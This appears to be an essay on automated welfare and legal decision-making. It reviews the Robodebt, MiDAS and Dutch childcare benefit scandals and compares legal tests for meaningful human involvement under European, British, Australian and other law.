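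Several safeguards should have caught the mistake. The department ran a pilot, and government lawyers could advise on whether the method was lawful. Recipients could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal free of charge. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme.

The pilot's results implied that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averages. Managers, who measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved, went ahead anyway. A long-serving employee later told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, concealed critical information and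 presented the scheme as lawful. Carney adds that the Ombudsman's office had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of its reports.

Appeals produced correct rulings but did not stop the scheme. Only about one debt in 2,000 came before the tribunal, which ruled against the method around 210 times at its first level. These hearings were private, the tribunal did not publish its reasons, and each ruling settled only one person's debt. The government never appealed to the tribunal's second level, where the hearing and the ruling would have been public. Carney calls this deliberate, and the inquiry found that it had shielded the government from bad publicity. The department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings, according to a passage quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted that she had never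 read a key ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The sums involved help explain why the government accepted its defeats. The debts totalled A$1.751 billion and averaged about A$2,200. If the 210 cases were of average size, losing them cost the government less than A$500,000, whereas losing one public appeal would have put the whole A$1.751 billion at risk.

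Critics had attacked the scheme publicly since the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the inquiry. A test case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato ended the scheme. The Federal Court declared her debt unlawful because an average was not evidence that she had been overpaid in any particular fortnight. The government then cancelled the debts and repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

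In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judge, Murphy (2021), approved the settlement of a class action for compensation. The government then set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. In 2023 it reported that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal" and described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. This new evidence allowed the claimants to reopen their case and allege that officials and ministers had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) set aside the first settlement and approved a new one, which Carney values at a further A$475 million.

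### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what their employers had reported, and issued a finding of fraud when the two did not match (Michigan Public, 2015). The agency made more than 26,000 such findings in 2014, over five times its yearly average. Fraud carried a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone accused of taking US$1,000 too much owed US$5,000, plus interest.

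A mismatch can have many innocent causes, and fraud requires an intention to deceive. The agency also made Liam's mistake on a smaller scale, by averaging wages over a quarter of a year. Suppose a worker earns US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as if she earned US$500 in every week that she claimed. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a problem with importing data also meant that the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

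Michigan's system, MiDAS, sent claimants a questionnaire before a finding of fraud and a notice after it, and they could appeal to an administrative law judge. It also referred more than a third of the cases to staff. But many people never saw the questionnaire or the notice. Claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal case that reached an appeals court in 2019, said that MiDAS had posted the questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used. They had ten days to reply, and silence could lead to a finding of fraud. They then had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the decision only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

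Those who did appeal had to wait for a judge. In August 2015 the agency withdrew 8,500 of the waiting cases and gave them to its own staff. FOX 17 (2015) reports that by September the staff had reviewed 7,328 of them and confirmed fraud in 582, or 8 per cent. This was strong evidence that thousands of other findings were wrong, including unchallenged ones. But the agency did not finish reviewing the unchallenged findings until two years later, after a member of Congress had pressed for a full review.

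The best-known figure comes from the first batch, in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings were not fraud, a failure rate of 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count, which covers every unappealed finding from October 2013 to August 2015.

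| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70 per cent. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, so about 93 per cent of all the findings had gone unchallenged.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The 93 per cent is therefore the error rate for accusations of fraud, and the system was wrong much less often about whether claimants had been overpaid. However, an accusation of fraud multiplied the debt by five.

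Findings that had passed through an investigator (the second row of the table) were wrong about half as often as the others, though part of the difference may be due to which cases the software referred. An error rate of 44 per cent is still very high for decisions that a person had looked at. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, explains why. In 72 per cent of the reversals among these cases, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. This was the agency's accepted practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator could follow procedure and still reach the same wrong answer as the software.

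Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, after press reports and a federal lawsuit. In February 2017, it agreed with the plaintiffs to make the change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A review led to refunds of more than US$20.8 million.

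Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015, claimants argued that the state had taken their money without due process. The courts first had to decide whether the claimants had sued in time, and then whether anyone could claim damages from the state for breaching its constitution in this way. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could. The state settled for US$20 million, shared among about 3,000 people. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved the agreement in January 2024. That was more than eight years after the automated findings stopped.

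### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance, based on what they expect to pay, and the benefits department of the tax authority settles the amount later. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Separate anti-fraud teams investigated childminding agencies and stopped the allowance for whole groups of the agencies' clients at once.

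The department then recovered money on an all-or-nothing basis. Suppose Samira's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays €10,000 and she has to pay the other €2,000, but she has proof of paying only €1,500. If the allowance fell in proportion to the missing €500, she would repay about €417. But the department interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove the full payment had no right to any allowance, so she would have to repay all €10,000. If officials also decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they would refuse her an affordable repayment plan.

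Samira could object to the department, appeal to a district court, and appeal again to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes. In both courts, independent human judges had the parents' arguments in front of them. Under the benefits statute, a person owed the whole of any amount the department recovered. For years the Division read this, together with the childcare rules, to mean that the department could not claim less, however harsh the result. Lower courts generally followed that reading.

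In October 2019 the Division reversed its position and ruled that the department had to grant the allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and had to consider hardship before recovering money. Parliament had not amended the provision, so this milder reading had been possible all along.

There was a serious argument for the earlier position. Parliament had wanted strict action against benefit fraud, and judges who soften a statute because they dislike its effects take over a choice that belongs to elected lawmakers. But equity in Aristotle's sense supports a more lenient reading, because it is hard to believe that many members of parliament would have demanded €10,000 for a missing €500. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the administrative courts had for years neglected their duty to protect individual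 citizens. In its own review, published in 2021, the Division accepted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

Judges sometimes ruled for a parent. In March 2017 the Council of State found that the department had wrongly stopped an allowance during one of its group investigations. Within days Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the department, advised her managers that the department had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice. Later that year the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in the same investigation, but this did not lead to a general remedy either.

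Journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions until the department could no longer defend its account. The court changed its interpretation of the law, the parliamentary committee published its report, and the government resigned in January 2021. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### Why being right was not enough

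All three agencies made people prove that they had done nothing wrong.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person had to show | Earnings in each fortnight, up to five years back | That a mismatch was not fraud | Payment of the full cost of childcare |
| Who had approved the method | Department | Agency | Department and courts |
| Rulings or reviews in people's favour | About 210 first-level tribunal rulings | 92% of withdrawn appeals found not to be fraud | A 2017 court ruling and an Ombudsman's report |
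| What ended the practice | A test case in a public court | Press reports and a lawsuit | Press, parliament and a change of mind by the court |

Automation makes this reversal tempting. When an officer had to investigate each suspected overpayment, an accusation took several hours of work, so the agency had a reason to pursue only strong cases. Generating a letter takes almost no work, but the recipient may need days to find the old payslips to answer it. The agency then treats silence as an admission. As the appeal formula predicts, errors that nobody contests stay in place, and in these scandals the agencies also collected money on them.

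Individual victories changed little because each agency could treat them as exceptions. The Australian tribunal, the Michigan staff who reopened the appeals and the Dutch Ombudsman each looked at a small group of people and found that most had been treated badly. None could force the agency to apply that finding to everyone else. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester that gives other reasons why controls have failed in such cases, including political pressure for strict welfare rules, complicated procedures for redress and a lack of legal aid.

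Some scholars conclude that software was not the real cause. Carney thinks it a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, since it mostly removed people from an existing process of data matching. The Dutch affair supports this view even more strongly, because people took every important step. But the officers Robodebt removed used to phone employers, and without software the department could not have raised as many debts each week as it had previously raised in a year. The scandals are therefore weak evidence about whether machines can judge well, but much better evidence that staff, lawyers and appeal statistics may all fail to stop an agency that wants the wrong answer.

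Each case points to a different remedy. Robodebt's software calculated its averages correctly, so formal checking of the code would not have prevented the failure. The fault was in the instruction to use those averages. The scheme needed either a lawyer with the power to block its launch or a rule that an agency which loses a case must appeal or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. Such a rule could have ended the scheme in 2017.

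Michigan needed an audit, and a very small one would have been enough. If 85 per cent of the software's findings were wrong, an auditor who reviewed ten at random would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least five errors. The auditor would have had to come from outside the agency, because its own staff considered averaging acceptable.

Outsiders were already looking at the Dutch parents' cases, but the parents needed judges who believed they could depart from a harsh result. A hardship clause in the statute would have removed the judges' doubt. Asking how many other families their reading of the law was ruining might also have removed it, since a judge who sees one parent with missing receipts can easily take her for an exception.

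### Reforms up to 2026

The Netherlands has adopted that remedy. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits statute, and since 2022 a public register has listed algorithms that government bodies use. Michigan now requires trained staff to make findings of fraud, which addresses the 85 per cent error rate better than the 44 per cent one. Australia has done the most to rebuild its safeguards, but the most important part is still missing.

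The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) lists 57 recommendations. They include a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings, publication of those rulings, and a duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. On automation, the Commission asked for a consistent legal framework, a clear path to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected the one that would have ended the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents.

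A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It can publish anonymised rulings in welfare cases, and its president can refer a recurring problem to ministers, departments or a revived advisory council. A department then has three months to report to the council on what it has done. If the tribunal uses these powers, the government can no longer keep its defeats out of public view, as it did with 210 earlier ones. The tribunal had closed 4,358 welfare cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 welfare rulings by the end of July.

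Two later problems show how much depends on a case reaching the tribunal. In 2024, shortly before the new tribunal replaced it, the old tribunal ruled that the department had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The department promptly suspended recovery of the affected debts, and the issue became the new tribunal's first referral, though the council decided not to hold an inquiry. The second problem was that, from April 2022, software cancelled unemployment payments in a way that did not match the law. Neither tribunal picked this up, and the department paused the cancellations only after it noticed the mismatch itself.

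British claimants fared worse in a similar dispute about earnings. Carney reports that Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, penalised people when their pay date did not match the period in which they had earned the money, which is a real example of Dana's problem. The government refused to rebuild the system after rulings against it because of the cost.

Carney worries most about a future scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality. The Federal Court could stop Robodebt because it broke the law. A lawful but inaccurate method might survive judicial review, and appeals would again correct one debt at a time. Carney also cites Jacob Priergaard, who argues that the reforms do not remove the original motive. The department that delivers welfare cannot change policy, so when it has to find budget savings, it can offer only cheaper service or stricter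 enforcement.

The framework for automated decisions would matter most for such a scheme, but it does not yet exist. The Australian government published a consultation paper in November 2024. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of the work. In early November it had still not said when a draft would appear, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a report by the Vietnamese news agency Tin Tức TTXVN. That month the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned that Australia risked repeating Robodebt.

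An independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill in September. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally bar them from automating discretionary judgements, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The lower house has not finished considering it.

Disclosure has advanced a little further. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) explains that from 10 December 2026, agencies and larger companies must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their software makes or helps make. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that when the Information Commissioner looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that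 they did so. Liam will learn from a general statement in a privacy policy that software was involved, but not that it averaged his wages.

The government has been extending automation to decisions that need more judgement than Robodebt's did. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that parliament passed a bill in August 2026 on the scheme that pays for disabled people's support, amid fears of another Robodebt. As iTnews described it in July, the bill allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion. According to its official explanation, people will keep their rights of review, and notices will tell them when a computer made the decision. But Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argued that such decisions would be harder to review.

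In aged care, assessors visit older people and record their needs, but a software tool then sets the level of support. The tool became compulsory in November 2025, two years after the government published its response to the Royal Commission. iTnews reports that assessors could not change the result, even when the tool placed someone whose health had declined on a lower level than before. By July 2026, the department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate had passed a bill to restore the assessors' professional judgement, but the bill still needed the lower house's approval.

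## What does the law count as real human involvement?

Australia's aged-care assessors took part in every case but could not correct any result. Any law that relies on human involvement needs a test to distinguish this kind of participation from real review. Some current tests are based on the reviewer's power to disagree, others on the information and time the reviewer had, and others on the reasons in the written decision.

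### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule applies to simple coded programs as well as AI, so it would cover Dana's refusal. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

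Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so its rights do not apply if an officer takes a real part in the decision. An agency therefore has a reason to exaggerate what its officers do. European and British regulators have tried to prevent this. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised their guidance: reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation, and must have the authority and competence to go against it.

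The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 to drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and shut out of its app. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their part had been much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. Breaches can also be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

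The EU's Court of Justice made it even harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by pointing to human involvement in its *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection, because the bank's staff could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not be treated as having made a decision.

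The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. *SCHUFA* is therefore unusual among the legal tests in depending on what happens across many cases, not on what one employee did. But the Court did not say how strong the score's influence must be. Agreement between scores and decisions is not enough to measure that influence, because the judge in Dane County usually reached the same result as the risk score without seeing it.

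In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the credit agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency wanted to protect trade secrets, a regulator or court would have to weigh its interest against hers.

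An explanation of this kind would help Dana more than an officer's signature. If she read "With a weekly income of €150, you would have received the allowance", she would see immediately that the software had misread her wages. But under Article 22, she has a right to that explanation only if the decision was automated. If an officer has genuinely reviewed the refusal, Dana has to rely on other law.

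### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also includes similar tools in arbitration and other private dispute resolution, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The list excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from rulings. The Act's preamble says that AI can support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

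Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. This division is awkward because the Act addresses automation bias through the developer's design, while the reviewers' employer controls the workload that makes them hurry. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately, but it sets no such rule for judges or benefits officers.

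Article 86 partly closes the gap in Dana's rights. Someone affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made it. But the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover the program that refused Dana or Robodebt's averaging.

Most of this is not yet in effect. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers amended the Act that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably have little effect before then.

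A court that wants to comply may give the oversight job to the judges who use the system. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines the skills, motives and biases that judges would bring to the job, concludes that it is too big for them alone, and proposes a different way to involve them. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls for dedicated oversight bodies, since individual judges may not fully control the systems they use. A judge can notice that one summary omits a date, but a body with access to many cases would be needed to notice that the tool regularly omits evidence from tenants.

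Training is another weakness. In a 2024 survey by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, 44 per cent of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, but only 9 per cent had received any training or information about it. The technology site HackerNoon reports that UNESCO published guidelines for courts in December 2025, with 15 principles that include human oversight. The guidelines are recommendations, so a litigant cannot have a ruling set aside merely because a court ignored them.

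### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as one from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

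Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data. Dana's claim contains information about her father's disability, so a British agency could automate a refusal only with explicit consent, or if the law authorised it and there was a substantial public interest.

The statute does not define "meaningful". It requires only that anyone applying the test consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can, with parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. They could therefore tighten the test or declare a weak form of review sufficient.

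A looser test applies to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to approve, refuse or affect them. An officer who signs 200 refusals a day without opening a file had that opportunity each time, so none of the refusals counts as entirely automated. Under the general rule, the same officer would probably not have been meaningfully involved in any of them.

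The ICO published draft guidance on the general rule in March 2026. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the reviewer must act while the decision can still change, have the power to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Every person's case must be reviewed this way, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should keep records of the reviews. A full statutory code is to follow. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, it is expected to take effect no earlier than 2027, and courts will have to take it into account from then on.

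The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers said their recruitment software only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. In one example, the software marks applicants green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications carefully and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same process can therefore include real review for successful applicants but not for the rest.

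Benefits officers could easily fall into the same habit, and Dana would be among the red cases. The ICO also rejects the argument that designing the system counts as human involvement. Designers finish their work before a particular person applies, so they cannot affect that person's result. The programmers who coded "earn" as "receive" would therefore not count as human involvement in Dana's refusal.

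Under the British rule, an organisation still benefits from claiming that its review is real. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) notes that the law uses human review both to decide whether the rules on automated decisions apply and as a duty in its own right. An agency that overstates its officers' role avoids the special safeguards until someone proves otherwise, even though people whose files nobody read need those safeguards most.

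### What judges must do themselves

The rules for judges are different and mostly concern responsibility. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises British judges on the risks and possible uses of AI. According to Wiggin's *AI and the judiciary*, judges must always read the underlying documents and are personally responsible for what they publish, but they do not necessarily have to disclose their use of AI if they followed the guidance.

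Sir Colin Birss, the judges' lead on AI, took a firmer position in a statement of October 2026. Under the statement, Legal Cheek reports, AI must not decide the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", and a judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. New tools can be introduced and overseen only through a central steering group, which could find out how a tool is affecting judges in general. However, a losing party cannot tell from the ruling whether software displaced the judge's reasoning, and may not even know that the judge used any.

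Birss's own examples suggest a more precise test, which is whether the judge formed a view before seeing the AI's output. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a ruling, and later explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. In April 2026 he described how judges use AI to remove identifying details from rulings. *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that they first write the ruling in the normal way and the software then suggests changes. A rule requiring this order would be easier to check than a ban on AI displacing the judge's reasoning, because the judge's earlier draft or notes would be dated.

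India's Gujarat High Court instead bars AI from drafting orders and from sentencing but allows it for research and support in drafting, as the Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms* explains. This ban depends on a fine distinction between drafting an order and helping to draft it, though a ban is still easier to state than a standard of involvement. By contrast, Lord Sales, the senior British judge who fears that reviewers will lose their skills, suggested in November 2026 that courts might eventually accept automated rulings in civil disputes over small sums, especially if both sides agree, according to the Bulgarian report of his speech.

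### Does the written reasoning show who decided?

Courts usually judge a decision by its reasons. Wisconsin's highest court did this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A trial judge had mentioned a high COMPAS risk score when sending Eric Loomis to prison for offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The higher court allowed judges to consider such scores if their rulings also gave other factors that independently supported the sentence. It also required the scores to come with warnings, including that they describe groups of offenders and that the developer keeps its method secret.

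Loomis lost, partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. That may well be true, but the test could not have revealed it if it were false. Nearly every serious case contains facts that could justify a long sentence, such as earlier convictions or the use of a gun. A judge whom the score has persuaded to add two years can honestly list those facts and satisfy the test, because it requires only that the reasons be sufficient for the sentence, whether or not they produced it.

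The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) shows what courts do when written reasons are visibly defective. A father wanted to move his two children from their private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ordered that the children stay at the school while the father pursued further appeals, but the ruling contained at least eleven wrong citations or quotations. One cited case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, did not exist, and the mother's lawyer had not supplied it.

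Three appeal judges agreed that the children should stay, but for different reasons. Two held that the order was right and declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case but did not find that the acting judge had used it. She said that if a machine had been the true decision-maker, the ruling would have infringed the constitutional right to have a court decide one's dispute. She then decided the matter again using real law and reached the same result.

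Opperman also quoted a much stricter ruling by India's Supreme Court from earlier that month. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, the court held that a decision that relies on invented cases is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not those cases affected the outcome. It set aside the decisions of two tribunals and ordered a fresh hearing.

The Indian rule gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, and it spares the losing party from having to prove that an invented citation affected the decision. But it is a poor test of human involvement. Under the rule, a judge who thought hard about a case but left one invented citation in the draft has made no decision, yet a draft the judge signed without reading is valid if its citations are correct. As software gets better at checking citations, the second kind of case will become more common relative to the first.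 The two South African judges who looked only at the result protected the children from another hearing, but their approach gives courts little reason to find out who did the reasoning.

Arbitration has an older test, from a dispute about a human assistant. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an award in 1999 as a trainee to the arbitrator Peter Reynolds. Reynolds gave his views first and substantially revised the draft. The losing company learned of the assistance from his bill and tried to have the award set aside. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. It reasoned that the parties had agreed to the assistance and that the question was whether Reynolds had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

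Milo also mentions an April 2026 report that the Quebec Superior Court had set aside an award because the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision to AI. Invented authorities again exposed this. Reynolds' award was safe partly because he could show his contributions before and after the draft. An arbitrator using AI could keep the same kind of evidence, including the instructions they gave the software and the changes they made to its text.

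### Does a decision need a mental process?

Australian judges have asked whether a computer-generated letter is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered details into a system that produced standard letters. The letter to Mr Pintarich appeared to accept about A$839,000 as full payment of his debt, including interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest, saying that nobody had decided to waive it.

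The Federal Court's appeal judges agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally has two parts, a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had never considered whether to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to automated decisions, and that people should be able to rely on a letter that any reasonable reader would take for a decision.

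The majority's test, which makes human thought a condition for a valid decision, can work against the people it seems to protect. In this case it meant the government was not bound by its own letter. It could also leave people refused by software with no "decision" to challenge. Australian social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision as that of the official in charge of the department. The person then has something to appeal against, but the legal requirement for a decision-maker is met even though no one has thought about the case.

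### Could a court detect a rubber stamp?

Suppose an officer has the training and authority to change refusals but signs Dana's after four seconds. The table shows what each test would find.

| Test | What it depends on | Would it expose the rubber stamp? |
|---|---|---|
| British intelligence services | An opportunity to affect the decision | No, because the officer had one |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to override, competence and support | Only if the officer lacked one of these |
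| ICO draft guidance | Active review of each person's data | Yes, if records show how the officer reviewed it |
| *SCHUFA* | How strongly results follow the software | Across many cases, but not in hers alone |
| *Loomis* | Independent reasons in the ruling | No, if the draft contains good reasons |
| The Indian ruling | Whether the cited cases exist | No, if the citations are real |
| *Pintarich* | A mental process that reached a conclusion | Only if the officer gives evidence about it |

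The tests based on power are the easiest to apply, since a court can read the officer's job description, but an officer can have power without using it. The tests based on written reasons worked better when writing reasons took effort. A judge who had to write ten pages on a case had probably thought about it, but a language model can now write those pages for someone who has not. The remaining tests are based on the time and information the officer had, but none of the statutes or rulings in the table sets a minimum time for review.

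American courts faced a similar problem in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), when livestock traders complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their fees without considering the evidence. The Supreme Court ruled that "the one who decides must hear". Staff could sift and summarise the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that lawyers should not question the Secretary about how he had reached his decision, just as they could not question a judge. The traders therefore had a right to have the Secretary consider the evidence, but almost no way to prove that he had not. Opperman was in much the same position in 2026, because she thought it would be improper to discuss the errors with the acting judge.

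An outsider can learn more from a reviewer's record across many cases. In 2019 the ICO suggested that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions might then count as solely automated, according to the Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

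When the software's error rate is known, an officer's constant agreement with it can be strong evidence that the officer isn't checking its drafts properly. In Los Angeles, 4 per cent of requests for default rulings deserved refusal. If the same share of drafts were wrong, the chance that an officer who noticed every error would approve 200 in a row would be 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 0.03 per cent. If only 1 per cent were wrong, the chance would be 13 per cent, and 200 straight approvals would prove little. An agency could get better evidence by adding a few files with known faults to the pile, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage screeners' monitors.

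Such evidence describes the officer's habits and cannot prove what happened to Dana's file. The law could address this by requiring the agency to prove that its review was real. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not persuade the court that its staff's involvement was more than a formality. A benefits tribunal could similarly treat a refusal as automated unless the agency's records showed which documents the officer opened, for how long, and what the officer made of the unusual payment. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That could be too short, since Robodebt's victims sometimes had to explain earnings from five years before. Logs also cannot show whether an officer thought about the pages they opened.

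### Should every use of AI require human review?

In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) argue that it makes little sense to apply the same safeguards whenever an agency uses AI. They were responding to a draft US government policy that would have required human review, public consultation and a right to opt out for any AI with a "meaningful" influence on benefits. They describe nine uses of AI in an unemployment office, which range from gathering a claimant's documents in one file or turning scanned pages into text to flagging suspected fraud, proposing a decision and deciding claims alone.

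They also point out that safeguards can disadvantage other claimants. If checking a form for blank answers counts as AI and many people opt out, the agency has to run two systems and everyone waits longer. The human process that opting out would preserve may also be poor. In 2022, nearly half of US food assistance refusals were wrong or made without proper notice. The government narrowed its definitions in the final policy of March 2024, but kept a single threshold that triggers a standard set of safeguards.

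Their preferred model is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefit before a hearing. The Court weighed the importance of the benefit to him, the risk of a mistake and how far an earlier hearing would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough. This approach avoids spending money on useless review, but it depends on knowing the risk of a mistake. The two sides in *Mathews* suggested reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which decisions they counted, and the Court found such figures a poor measure of fairness.

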